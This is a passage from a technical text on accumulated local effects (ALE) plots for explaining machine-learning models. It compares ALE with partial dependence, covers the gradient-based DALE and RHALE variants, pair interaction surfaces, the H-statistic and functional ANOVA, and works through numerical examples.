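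The method adds the distances over all the other inputs, then uses multidimensional scaling to place the categories along a line so that their spacing matches the distances as closely as possible. The positions on the line give the order. ALEPlot then moves each case one category up and one category down, where these exist, and averages the changes for each pair of neighbours. In Apley and Zhu's illustration, categories D and E are adjacent in the alphabet, but their cases have very different values of the other input. Reordering separates them and removes most of the extrapolation.

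In an additive model, the order of the categories does not affect the estimated difference between two of them, because the intermediate steps cancel. When inputs interact, each step averages over different cases, so going from A to C through B can give a different total from going there directly. The order can also change if the analyst adds or removes another input. Seldon's documentation says that there is no consistent version of ALE for categorical inputs, calls the results misleading and suggests leaving these inputs out. That warning is reasonable for comparisons between distant categories, but it seems too strict for neighbouring ones, whose difference is an ordinary average over real cases moved one step.

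### Computing cost

ALE needs 2n predictions for n cases, whatever the number of bins. PD needs K·n, because it predicts every case at each of K values of the input. With K = 50, PD therefore takes 25 times as many predictions. If the analyst increases K in proportion to n, to get a finer curve from more data, the number of predictions grows in proportion to n for ALE and to n² for PD.

Apley and Zhu timed both methods on a laptop, using a neural network fitted to the bicycle data and K = 100. Each ALE curve took less than a second and each PD curve about five seconds. For plots of two inputs at once, ALE requires 4n predictions and took less than a second, while PD requires K²·n and took about eight minutes. These times depend partly on putting all the altered cases into one large table and calling the model once. Calling it separately for each case typically takes orders of magnitude longer.

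Five seconds is rarely a reason to reject a method, and an analyst can speed up PD by using fewer values or a sample of the cases. The difference in speed matters more for slow models, large data sets and plots of many pairs of inputs.

### Using gradients: DALE

The computation ALE requires still grows with the number of inputs, because each input needs its own 2n predictions. In *DALE*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022) proposed a faster estimator for models with derivatives, such as neural networks. Differential accumulated local effects (DALE) takes the derivative ∂f/∂xj at each case's recorded values, averages these derivatives within each bin, multiplies each average by the bin's width and accumulates the results as before. Neural network software can compute the derivatives with respect to all inputs in a single pass, which takes about as much computation as one prediction per case.

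On the bicycle data, DALE took 1.39 seconds for all eleven inputs and ALE took 10.9. For a single input, DALE was slightly slower, at 1.17 seconds against 0.85. DALE's advantage was much larger in a test with 100,000 cases, 100 inputs and a network with six hidden layers, where ALE took 15 minutes and DALE took a few seconds. With DALE, the analyst can also store the derivatives and regroup them into different bins without calling the model again.

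DALE does not move any case, so wide bins do not cause extrapolation. Gkolemis and colleagues showed this with a function that behaves normally where x1 is close to x2 and diverges rapidly elsewhere. In *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, Chang and Chang (2025) ran a similar test 100 times with 1,000 cases. The table gives the average error of each method.

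| Number of bins | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 79.97 | 10.03 | 4.64 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| DALE | 3.15 | 1.62 | 3.09 | 4.76 | 5.01 |

With one bin, ALE moves cases far into the region where the function diverges. With 40 bins, ALE and DALE do equally well, but both do worse than DALE with five bins. This is because the function includes an interaction between x1 and a very noisy third input, and 25 cases per bin are too few to average out the noise. The function is an extreme case, chosen so that extrapolation produces large errors.

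DALE has its own weakness, because its result depends on where the cases fall within each bin. If f = x1² for the six cases above, the differences across the three bins are exactly 1, 3 and 5, so ALE gives the correct totals of 1, 4 and 9. The derivative is 2·x1, which averages 1.3, 2.9 and 4.9 in the three bins, so DALE gives totals of 1.3, 4.2 and 9.1. ALE recovers an additive function exactly at the bin edges, even from a handful of cases. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that DALE is unbiased if f is linear in the input within each bin, and warn that wide bins or a strongly curved f may introduce bias.

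Models without useful derivatives are a more serious problem for DALE. Chang and Chang fitted nearest-neighbour models to data from six additive functions at three levels of dependence. These models predict by averaging the outcomes of the most similar training cases. DALE had a larger error than ALE in 17 of the 18 combinations. A decision tree's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so DALE would give a flat curve for every input.

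Chang and Chang's estimator uses the same bins as ALE but calculates each case's slope from predictions at all the corners of a small box around the case, so it needs no derivatives. Its error was lower than ALE's in all 18 combinations. However, a box in p dimensions has 2^p corners, so with eight inputs the estimator needs 256 predictions per case, while ALE needs two. Chang and Chang describe ALE as a competitive choice that requires less computation when predictions away from the data are not a problem.

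### Choosing bin widths automatically: RHALE

With DALE, the analyst still has to choose the bins, and one width may not suit the whole range. For example, a model's predicted risk might rise steadily from age 20 to 60 and then change direction several times. Robust and heterogeneity-aware ALE (*RHALE*; Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same derivatives as DALE and adds a rule that makes bins wide where the average slope is constant and narrow where it changes.

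The rule uses the variance of the derivatives within each possible bin. Part of this variance comes from differences between cases with the same value of the input, which arise only from interactions. The rest comes from changes in the average slope across the bin, and this is the error that a wide bin introduces. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the first part, multiplied by the width of each bin and summed over the range, is the same however the range is divided. The division with the smallest total of variance times width therefore also has the smallest binning error.

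On its own, this would favour very narrow bins, so the rule includes two restraints. Each bin must hold a minimum number of cases, typically a twentieth of the data, and bins with more cases get a discount of up to 20%. The rule minimises

Σ (1 − 0.2·nk/n) · variance_k · width_k

where nk is the number of cases in bin k.

In the six-case example with f = x1·x2, the derivative with respect to x1 is x2, so the derivatives are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. A single bin from 0 to 3 has a variance of 1.1 and a score of 0.8 × 1.1 × 3 = 2.64. A single cut at 1 gives a total of 1.62. The original three bins each have a variance of 0.5, and their total is 1.40, the lowest of the three, so the rule would keep them. Merging bins would hide the steady rise in slope with x1.

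Real data sets can be cut in too many ways to try them all. RHALE sets up a grid of possible edges and uses dynamic programming, which builds the best cut of a long range from the best cuts of shorter ones. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of grid intervals, but takes only a couple of seconds with about 100 of them. The search needs no further predictions from the model.

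Gkolemis and colleagues tested RHALE on only 100 cases from the function in Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, where the slope of x2 is −5 or +5 depending on a third input. The true average slope is zero everywhere, but with 20 equal-width bins of about five cases each, many bin averages were far from zero. RHALE merged the whole range into one bin and came close to the right answer.

A harder test used a function whose average slope is 2, −2, 5, −10 and 0.5 on successive stretches, two of which each cover a twentieth of the range. Over 30 samples of 500 cases each, RHALE had a lower average error than any number of equal-width bins. On a neural network fitted to California house prices, RHALE's result was close to that of the best number of equal-width bins, which an analyst would not know in advance.

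All these comparisons used equal-width bins, so they do not show how much RHALE would improve on the quantile bins that Apley and Zhu recommend. RHALE is also limited to 20 bins by the usual requirement that each bin contain at least a twentieth of the cases. An auditor would have to lower that minimum for the lender's model that penalises only applicants aged 40. If the model were a tree, the auditor would need a different method.

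## Reading the curve when inputs interact

If a model is additive in an input, the ALE curve for that input shows how changing it affects every case's prediction. If the input interacts with others, the curve is an average of effects that differ between cases, and its shape depends partly on how the inputs are related in the data.

### What the curve recovers

Suppose f(x) = f1(x1) + g(x2, ..., xd), where g may contain any interactions among the other inputs. The term g cancels in every paired difference, so the local effect at a given x1 is f1′(x1), whichever cases the method averages over. The ALE curve for x1 therefore equals f1 up to a constant, a property Apley and Zhu call additive recovery.

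Multiplicative recovery applies to products, f(x) = f1(x1)·g(x2, ..., xd). The local effect of x1 is now f1′(x1)·g, and its average among cases with x1 = z is

f1′(z)·E[g | x1 = z]

If x1 is independent of the other inputs, the average of g is the same at every z. The ALE curve is then f1 multiplied by that average, up to an additive constant. An average of 3 makes the curve three times as steep as f1, an average of −1 turns it upside down, and an average of 0 makes it flat.

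If the inputs are dependent, the average of g changes along the range of x1, so the ALE curve no longer has the shape of f1. Partial dependence (PD) doesn't have this limitation, because it averages g over all cases at every value of x1. *Comparison of ALE and PDP* plots f = x1·x2·x3, and the PD curve for each input is a straight line. If all three inputs are positive, x1 and x2 rise together, and x3 is independent of both, the ALE curve for x1 bends upwards, because cases with a large x1 also have a large x2. Apley and Zhu doubt whether recovering f1 is desirable in such a case.

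Apley, writing alone, called these properties "unbiasedness" in the first version of the paper. Apley and Zhu changed the term to "recovery" in the later version, but *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) still presents ALE as a way to estimate unbiased effects when inputs are correlated. Grömping points out that this claim is correct if f is purely additive or, with independent inputs, purely multiplicative. Many fitted models are neither; even x1² + x1·x2 is not a sum or a product of a function of x1 and a function of x2.

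If x1 is independent of all the other inputs, ALE and PD give the same curve for any smooth f, apart from a constant, because both then average over the same distribution. They also agree if f is additive in x1, so they can differ only if x1 both interacts with other inputs and depends on them.

### The product of two correlated inputs

Apley and Zhu illustrate the difference with f = x1·x2, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. The ALE curve for x1 takes four steps to derive.

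1. The local effect of x1 is ∂f/∂x1 = x2.
2. Among cases with x1 = z, the average of x2 is ρz.
3. Integrating ρz up to x1 gives ½ρx1² plus a constant.
4. The average of x1² is 1, so centring the curve gives ALE(x1) = ½ρ(x1² − 1).

The PD curve is x1 times the overall average of x2, which is 0, so it is flat for every ρ.

Apley's first version of the paper leaves out the ½, which the later version with Zhu includes. Without the ½, the formula gives the centred M plot. The M plot averages the predictions themselves, so it gives x1·ρx1 = ρx1². Its slope is twice that of the ALE curve because it also includes the effect of x2, which tends to be higher in cases with higher x1.

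With ρ = 0.8, the three curves have these heights:

| Curve, centred | x1 = −2 | x1 = −1 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALE | 1.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| M plot | 2.4 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 2.4 |

The ALE curve is U-shaped, although f contains no squared term. For any single case, x2 is fixed, so the prediction is a straight line in x1. The curve bends because the cases on the left mostly have a negative x2, so their lines slope down, while those on the right mostly have a positive x2. An analyst who saw only the ALE curve might wrongly conclude that f contains x1².

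If ρ = 0, the ALE curve is also flat, even though the predictions have a variance of 1 and x1 affects every case in which x2 is not 0. The positive and negative local effects cancel at each value of x1. ALE solves the problem of extrapolation, but it does not prevent this cancellation.

Even at ρ = 0.8, positive and negative effects partly cancel in the ALE curve. Among cases with x1 = 0.5, x2 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The curve has a slope of 0.4 at this point, but x2 is negative in about a quarter of these cases, so raising x1 lowers their predictions. At x1 = 0, half the cases have a positive slope and half a negative one. These slopes average to zero, so the curve is level.

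### Which main effect is right?

Apley and Zhu write that with a strong interaction and dependent inputs, it is unclear whether main effects are meaningful at all, and whether PD's flat line is more or less meaningful than ALE's U-shaped curve. Their argument for the ALE curve is that if ρ is large and positive, the local effect of x1 is mostly positive when x1 is above 0 and mostly negative when it is below, as for a quadratic function. But they call the debate "largely academic", because nobody should interpret main effects alone when strong interactions are present.

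Grömping rejects this defence. Analysts usually draw main effects first, before they know which inputs interact, so she argues that these plots need to give sensible results even when there are interactions. She worked out what each method estimates for a linear model with an interaction and normally distributed inputs:

f = β0 + β1·x1 + β2·x2 + β3·x1·x2

The local effect of x2 is β2 + β3·x1. PD uses the overall mean of x1, written μ1, so its slope is β2 + β3·μ1 everywhere. ALE uses the mean of x1 among cases with the given x2. Its slope is therefore

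β2 + β3·μ1 + β3·(σ12/σ22)·(x2 − μ2)

where σ12 is the covariance of the inputs, σ22 is the variance of x2 and μ2 is its mean. The last term appears only if the inputs are both correlated and interacting. Integrating it gives a curve with a quadratic part, ½β3·(σ12/σ22)·x2². Apley and Zhu's product is the special case in which β3 is 1, the other coefficients and both means are 0, and both variances are 1.

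Grömping's numerical example, which showed earlier how much correlation distorts the M plot, is f = 200 + x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.1·x1·x2, with means of 10 and 50 and standard deviations of 2 and 5. Her formulas give these changes in each curve as x2 increases:

| Curve for x2 | Correlation | Change from 40 to 50 | Change from 50 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | any | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ALE | −0.9 | +6.8 | +3.2 |
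| ALE | 0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ALE | 0.9 | +3.2 | +6.8 |
| M plot | −0.9 | −13.0 | −20.2 |
| M plot | 0.9 | +23.0 | +30.2 |

The function is the same in every row, but the ALE curve bends down if the correlation is negative and up if it is positive. Grömping objects that part of the interaction has entered the main effect only because the inputs are correlated. The M plot, which is widely rejected, has a quadratic part of the same kind, exactly twice as large. She argues that if an ALE curve may include part of an interaction with a correlated input, one could equally defend the M plot for including that input's main effect. In her view, ALE has the same problem with local changes that the M plot has with the function itself. She concludes that ALE is conceptually flawed whenever both correlation and interaction matter, and that PD is the only conceptually convincing method of the three.

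She is right that the shape of an ALE curve depends on the correlation, but the comparison with the M plot goes too far. In the product with ρ = 0.8, the ALE curve has a slope of 0.8 at x1 = 1. This is the average change in the prediction per unit of x1 when one raises x1 slightly for the cases near that value and changes nothing else. The M plot's slope of 1.6 there does not describe the average effect of changing x1 alone. The M plot can also slope for an input that the model ignores, whereas the ALE curve for such an input is flat.

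PD also depends on the data, even though it ignores the correlation between the inputs. In Grömping's example, its slope is −0.5 + 0.1·μ1, where μ1 is the mean of x1. The mean is 10, so the slope is +0.5. If the mean were 0, the slope would be −0.5 for the same function.

ALE and PD measure different things, as Grömping's shortcut for computing PD shows. She shuffles the values of one input among the cases, which removes its correlation with the other inputs, and then applies ALE. The result approximates the PD curve with less computation. In the product with ρ = 0.8, shuffling x1 would flatten ALE's U-shaped curve into PD's straight line. But the shuffled data contain unrealistic combinations of inputs, so the shortcut brings back the extrapolation that ALE was designed to avoid.

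Grömping accepts that this is a serious problem for flexible models. She simulated 2,000 cases from her example with a correlation of −0.9 and fitted a random forest with one randomly chosen input available at each split. The forest explained 95.3% of the variation in the outcome, and a linear model of the correct form explained 96.2%. But on a grid that included the combinations missing from the data, the forest's mean squared error was 336, against 0.044 for the linear model. The forest's PD curve for x2 was almost flat. Its ALE curve rose at roughly the true slope through the middle of the range but fell slightly towards the ends, where there were few cases. Grömping was still not confident that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable.

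The choice between PD and ALE sometimes makes little difference on real data. Grömping fitted a random forest and a linear model with a few interactions to the fuel economy of 392 cars. Engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90 and interacted strongly. The PD and ALE curves for the four inputs she compared were fairly similar in both models, except for horsepower in the linear model. PD, unlike ALE, includes predictions for rare combinations of inputs, such as high horsepower with a small engine. She thinks the horsepower curves probably differ because the linear model predicts large interaction effects for these combinations.

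She recommends PD together with individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each marked at the case's actual value, as Goldstein and colleagues suggested. This is sound advice even for someone who prefers ALE. ALE suits an analyst who wants the average effect of small changes in cases like those in the data, while PD suits one who wants the average effect of giving every case the same value, provided the model predicts well for the resulting combinations. A reader couldn't tell from either curve that f is x1·x2, so Apley and Zhu are right that one also has to look at the interaction.

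### Do interactions affect ALE values?

Some descriptions of ALE imply that this problem does not exist. Okoli (2024) states in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* that whether a model contains interactions does not affect its ALE values, and counts this as an advantage over PD. The 2025 description of Okoli's R package *ale* repeats the statement.

Adding an interaction between correlated inputs to a model can change the ALE curve for one of them. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ = 0.8. The ALE curve for x1 is the straight line x1. Adding the interaction x1·x2 to the model changes the curve to x1 + 0.4(x1² − 1). Its height at x1 = 2 increases from 2 to 3.2, and below x1 = −1.25 it falls as x1 increases instead of rising.

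If ρ were 0, this particular interaction would change neither the ALE curve nor the PD curve, so ALE would have no advantage. Other interactions can affect ALE even when the inputs are uncorrelated. In Grömping's example with a correlation of 0, the ALE curve for x2 has a slope of +0.5. Removing the term 0.1·x1·x2 and keeping the other coefficients changes the slope to −0.5.

Okoli's reason is that ALE decomposes the model cleanly, but this supports only a narrower claim. Apley and Zhu split f into main effects and interaction terms, and adjust each interaction term so that its own ALE main effects are zero. For the product x1·x2, the adjusted term is x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²). Adding this term to a model would not change the ALE curve of either input. That is true by construction, but a learning algorithm can also fit interactions that don't have this form. The part of an interaction that never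 affects the main curves is the part whose local effects cancel, averaging to zero at every value of the input, and Okoli presents this cancellation as an advantage.

### Reading a curve across its range

In the earlier example of a hospital model, the ALE curve for age rose by 0.02 between 30 and 50 and by 0.12 between 50 and 80. If the model is additive in age, a 30-year-old patient's predicted risk would be 0.14 higher if the patient were 80 and otherwise the same. That figure may be wrong for every patient if age interacts with other inputs.

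The ALE curve for the product with ρ = 0.8 rises by 1.6 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2. The table shows where this total comes from.

| Stretch of x1 | Average x2 of cases at its midpoint | Rise in the ALE curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Each row describes a different set of cases. If a case with x2 = 0.2 moved from x1 = 0 to x1 = 2, its prediction would rise by 0.4, not 1.6. For a case with x2 = 1.4, the prediction would rise by 2.8, and for one with x2 = −0.5 it would fall by 1. It would rise by 1.6 only for a case with x2 = 0.8.

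The curve should be read one short stretch at a time. The slope at x1 = 1.5 is 1.2, so for cases near 1.5, a small increase in x1 raises the prediction by an average of 1.2 per unit. In the hospital model, one more year of age raises the predicted risk by an average of 0.001 among patients aged 30 to 50, and by 0.004 among those aged 50 to 80. The total of 0.14 is the sum of these local changes from age 30 to 80, with different patients contributing at different ages.

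Apley and Zhu also caution that, even for an additive model, the curve may give the right effect over the whole range only while the inputs together stay within the region covered by the training data. Their simulation showed that a tree can be nearly additive where it has data and behave quite differently where it has none. To predict what happens to one case after a large change in an input, an analyst should compute that case's ICE curve and check whether the data include similar cases at the new value.

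### Effects on predictions and effects in the world

Even when read correctly, an ALE curve describes only changes in the model's predictions. Zhu and Apley say that explaining f in this way amounts to finding the "direct effects" of its inputs, a term from causal inference for effects that do not pass through other variables. They warn against treating results from a model fitted to observational data as causal effects on the outcome. In the pneumonia example, an ALE curve could accurately show that the model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, but it would not show that asthma protects them.

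Including a relevant input can mislead, as can leaving one out, which Zhu and Apley's regression of scurvy on citrus alone does. Suppose the analyst adds vitamin C intake to that model, and the model then relies on it entirely. The ALE curve for citrus would be flat, because the calculation holds vitamin C fixed while it changes citrus. The flat curve describes the model correctly, but a sailor who eats fresh citrus gets more vitamin C and is less likely to develop scurvy. Zhu and Apley accept this difference. They want an input that f doesn't use to receive no importance, and they note that this rule need not hold in causal inference. They still consider direct effects useful, for instance for choosing which variables to investigate in a follow-up study.

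PD has the same limits. If the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion and f correctly gives the average outcome for every combination of inputs in the data, the slope of an ALE curve at each value of x1 is also the average causal effect of a small change in x1 on the outcome for people who have that value. The rise between two distant values still combines effects on different people, so it may not equal the average effect of moving any one group from the lower value to the higher.

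## Measuring the interaction between two inputs

Second-order ALE measures how the local effect of one input changes with another input, producing a surface over both inputs. For f = x1·x2, the main-effect curves can be flat or U-shaped depending on the data, but the surface recovers the product, apart from terms that involve one input alone.

### Building the surface

For a smooth function, the calculation for inputs xj and xl starts from

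h(xj, xl) = ∫∫ E[∂²f/∂xj∂xl | Xj = zj, Xl = zl] dzj dzl

where both integrals start at the lowest value of the input. The estimator replaces the second derivative with the four-corner difference, so it also works for trees.

1. Cut the range of each input into K intervals at its quantiles, which gives a grid of K² cells.
2. For each case, compute four predictions, with the two inputs set to each corner of the case's cell and the other inputs left as recorded. Take the change from left to right along the top edge and subtract the same change along the bottom edge.
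3. Average these differences within each cell.
4. At each grid point, add up the averages of all the cells below and to the left of it. This total estimates h.
5. Treat h as if it were a model, compute its ALE main effect for each of the two inputs, and subtract both.
6. Subtract the average of the result over all cases.

Any part of f that involves only one of the two inputs, or neither, cancels in step 2. For f = x1·x2, the difference in a cell with edges a and b for x1, and c and d for x2, is

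(bd − ad) − (bc − ac) = (b − a)(d − c)

This is the cell's area. Step 4 adds up these areas, so h at a point is the area of the rectangle between that point and the bottom left corner of the grid.

In an example with eight cases, the grid has four cells, each with an area of 1, and edges at 0, 1 and 2 for both inputs. Three cases are in the bottom left cell, three in the top right, and one in each of the others. Across the first interval of x1, h rises by 1 for the three cases in the bottom cell and by 2 for the one in the top cell, an average of 1.25. Across the second interval the average rise is 1.75, so the main effect of x1 on h is 1.25 at x1 = 1 and 3 at x1 = 2. The main effect of x2 is the same by symmetry.

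| Top right corner of cell | Cases in cell | h (step 4) | After removing main effects (step 5) | After removing the mean (step 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.375 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | −2.25 | −0.375 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −2.25 | −0.375 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 4 | −2 | −0.125 |

The last two steps change the heights but not the interaction. The four-corner difference of the final column is −0.125 + 0.375 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1, the area of the top right cell.

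In the earlier example of standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, the final surface is Apley and Zhu's adjusted term, x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²). Adding the mean of f, which is ρ, and the two U-shaped main effects to this surface gives exactly x1·x2. With ρ = 0.8, the pieces add up as follows.

| Point (x1, x2) | Mean | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Pure interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
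| (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| (2, −2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −7.2 | −4 |

The mean and the main effects account for most of the prediction at (2, 2), a typical combination for these data. At (2, −2), which is very rare, their sum differs from the prediction by 7.2, and the interaction accounts for this difference.

A pair's surface is an average over the remaining inputs, so effects can cancel again. In their slides, *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models*, Apley and Zhu state that ALE recovers the interaction of two inputs as long as no interaction of three or more inputs involves both of them. In f = x1·x2·x3, the second derivative with respect to x1 and x2 is x3. If all three inputs are independent with a mean of zero, this derivative averages to zero everywhere. Every main effect and every pair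 surface is then flat, although every input affects the predictions. A lender's model could treat age in opposite ways depending on a combination of two other inputs, and no plot of age with just one of them would reveal it.

### Two displays of the bike-rental model

Analysts can plot the interaction alone, or add the mean and the two main effects to show the joint effect. The choice matters for the bicycle rental model that Apley and Zhu used for their timings. This model is a neural network with one hidden layer of ten nodes, fitted to 17,393 hourly rental counts from Washington's Capital Bikeshare system in 2011 and 2012. Its eleven inputs describe the time, the type of day and the weather. In cross-validation, it explained about 90% of the variation in rentals.

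The main effects look sensible. Predicted rentals peak around 8 am and again at 5 to 6 pm, are highest in September and October, and fall as the wind gets stronger. They also fall as the weather situation worsens, on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

The interaction between hour and weather alone changes predicted rentals by about −50 to +60, a span of 110, which is almost as large as the whole main effect of weather. Bad weather reduces predicted rentals most during the rush hours, whereas without an interaction the reduction would be the same at every hour.

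The joint plot shows that worse weather lowers predicted rentals at every hour, but around midnight the pure interaction rises as the weather gets worse. The pure interaction measures departures from the sum of the main effects, so its slope can have the opposite sign to the actual effect. Suppose the main effect of bad weather is a drop of 60 rentals, but the drop at midnight is only 10. The pure interaction at midnight then has to rise by 50 to make up the difference. A reader who saw only the pure plot might wrongly conclude that people hire more bicycles on wet nights. Apley and Zhu generally find the joint plot clearer, and use the pure plot to judge how large the interaction is.

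They also suggest that a multiplicative model might suit these data better. If bad weather cuts rentals by a fixed percentage, it removes more rentals at busy hours, and the interaction would disappear in a model of the logarithm of rentals. Some other interactions would remain. Zhu and Apley later fitted a network to the logarithm of the counts and found a strong interaction between the hour and whether it was a working day. The rush-hour peaks disappear on days off, which a fixed percentage change could not produce.

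In the same 2020 analysis, ALE and partial dependence (PD) give different curves for "feeling temperature", which takes account of humidity and wind. The ALE curve rises until about 26°C and then falls, while the PD curve keeps rising even above 40°C. Apley and Zhu attribute the difference to extrapolation and prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. Extrapolation is a plausible explanation, since PD combines a feeling temperature of 40°C with the recorded temperatures of winter days. But common sense is weak evidence here because actual temperature is a separate input, and neither curve shows the effect of both rising together in hotter weather.

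### Empty cells

Every interval in a main-effect plot contains cases, but a two-dimensional grid can have empty cells. The hour of the day has 24 distinct values and the weather score has 4, so ALEPlot's grid has at most 23 × 3 = 69 cells, with about 250 cases per cell on average. For two inputs with many distinct values and K = 100, the grid would have 10,000 cells, with fewer than two cases per cell on average. If the inputs are also correlated, the corners of the grid may be empty.

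Step 4 needs a value for every cell, so ALEPlot fills each empty cell with a weighted average of the differences in the nearest non-empty cells. It uses ten of these cells, or fewer if fewer contain a tenth of the training data. It can also mark the empty cells with black rectangles.

Apley and Zhu prove that the filled-in value often does no harm. Suppose the bottom left corner of the grid is empty because the inputs are negatively correlated. Adding 5 to the difference in an empty cell there raises h by 5 everywhere above and to the right of the cell. Both main effects of h also rise by 5 beyond the cell. After both are subtracted, every point in the region with data is therefore 5 lower than it would otherwise have been, and subtracting the mean removes this shift. The argument applies to any empty cell outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape containing all the cases.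 A gap inside the hull is more serious, because the filled-in value can change the surface where there are cases.

If no patients are both very old and very heavy, any method that draws a surface for age and weight must either fill in that region without data or leave it blank, even if it avoids extrapolating in the other inputs.

### Finding the pairs worth plotting

A model with d inputs has d(d − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, which is 55 for the eleven bike inputs and 4,950 for a model with 100. At the speeds Apley and Zhu measured, computing the 55 ALE surfaces would take less than a minute, and computing the 55 PD surfaces would take about seven hours. Few people would want to read every surface, so analysts need a number for ranking the pairs.

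The best-known one is Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic. It uses the fact that if two inputs do not interact, their joint PD surface is the sum of their two PD curves. After centring all three to have a mean of zero,

H² = Σ [PD12(x1, x2) − PD1(x1) − PD2(x2)]² / Σ PD12(x1, x2)²

where both sums run over the cases. The numerator measures how far the surface is from that sum, and the denominator measures how much the surface varies in total. A related version compares f with the PD of one input plus the joint PD of all the others, which shows whether that input interacts with anything. An analyst can compute this version first and then examine pairs only for the inputs that score highly.

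H² is unreliable when its denominator is small. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) explains that if neither input matters, the numerator and denominator are both close to zero, which makes their ratio unstable. In a simulation in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), H was highest for two pairs of irrelevant inputs and failed to detect the only true interaction. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) found similar false alarms, most of which disappeared when the denominator was dropped. Without the denominator, the score is in the units of the prediction, so tiny interactions get tiny scores.

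Even without the denominator, a random forest trained on correlated inputs still showed a moderate interaction between two inputs that do not interact in the true formula. The joint PD surface is evaluated only at combinations that occur in the data, but each single curve averages over combinations that do not, so extrapolation errors can look like an interaction. Herbinger and colleagues also note that H has the same extrapolation problem as PD.

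The correlation between the inputs affects H² even when f is known exactly because, as *REPID* (2022) points out, the numerator and denominator both depend on the joint distribution of the two inputs. The following values are for standard normal inputs.

| Function | H² at ρ = −0.8 | H² at ρ = 0 | H² at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| (x1 − x2)² | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20.5 |

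Herbinger and colleagues describe H as standardised between 0 and 1, but it can exceed 1, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) states. In the last column, x1 and x2 are nearly equal, so (x1 − x2)² hardly varies over the data. Its interaction term, −2·x1·x2, varies a great deal, but the squared terms offset most of that variation. H also has no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. A test of whether H is larger than chance would produce requires refitting the model without the interaction, which is not always feasible. Computing H on a sample of the cases saves time but makes it less stable.

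Zhu and Apley suggest using the variance of the pure ALE interaction over the data instead. This avoids both the small denominator and PD's extrapolation, and they used it to find that the working-day input interacts most strongly with the hour. But the variance also depends on the correlation ρ between the inputs. For f = x1·x2 with standard normal inputs, it is (1 − ρ²)², which falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.13 at ρ = 0.8 because the main effects account for part of the product. A low score can therefore mean that the interaction rarely changes predictions beyond what the main effects already show, even if f contains a large product term.

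Neither ranking of pairs would detect f = x1·x2·x3 with independent inputs that average zero. For that, Zhu and Apley add up the mean, all the main effects and all the pair interactions to form an approximation f2, and compute

R² = 1 − Var(f − f2) / Var(f)

An R² near 1 means that interactions of three or more inputs are negligible, so the plots of single inputs and pairs describe nearly everything the model does on these data. For the three-way product, f2 is zero everywhere and R² is 0. The ALE pieces don't minimise the error, so R² can be negative. For f = (x1 − x2)²·x3, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8 and x3 is independent of them, all standard normal, R² is −0.08. A low R² doesn't show which inputs are responsible, and computing R² requires the surfaces for all the pairs.

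### ALE and functional ANOVA

A functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes f as the sum of a constant, a function of each input, a function of each pair of inputs, and so on up to a function of all the inputs. The ALE pieces also add up to f. But moving a function of x1 from a pair's piece into the main effect of x1 never changes the sum, so each method needs a rule for dividing f up.

If the inputs are independent, the usual rule makes all the pieces uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of f. For dependent inputs, Hooker proposed a rule in 2007 that minimises the squared error between f and the sum of the pieces, weighted by how common each combination of inputs is, so predictions far from the data have little or no influence. The rule also requires "hierarchical orthogonality", meaning each piece must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs.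 For example, the piece for x1 and x2 must be uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) sets out for three inputs that this applies only when one piece's inputs are a subset of the other's, so the main effects of x1 and x2 may be correlated.

ALE splits a model into pieces, each of which has no ALE effect belonging to any other piece. For example, the pure interaction of two inputs has no ALE main effects, and a main effect has no ALE interactions. The pieces can still be correlated. In the product with ρ = 0.8, the correlation between the pure interaction and the main effect of x1 is 0.57.

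Apley and Zhu argue that their rule is more useful for plotting. In f = x1 + x2 with correlated inputs, the correct main effects are x1 and x2, which are correlated, so any decomposition that requires uncorrelated main effects must get them wrong. This argument doesn't apply to Hooker's decomposition, which allows correlated main effects. With no interaction, x1 and x2 add up to f and satisfy all of Hooker's conditions. According to *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), the solution is unique under mild conditions, so Hooker's method would return x1 and x2 as the main effects.

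A different extension of the independent-input formula fails because it gives an additive function an interaction. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) works out the consequences of this extension, which defines each piece as the average over cases with the given input values, minus the lower-order pieces. The main effects are then centred M plots. The table compares the methods for standard normal inputs with ρ = 0.8, leaving out constants.

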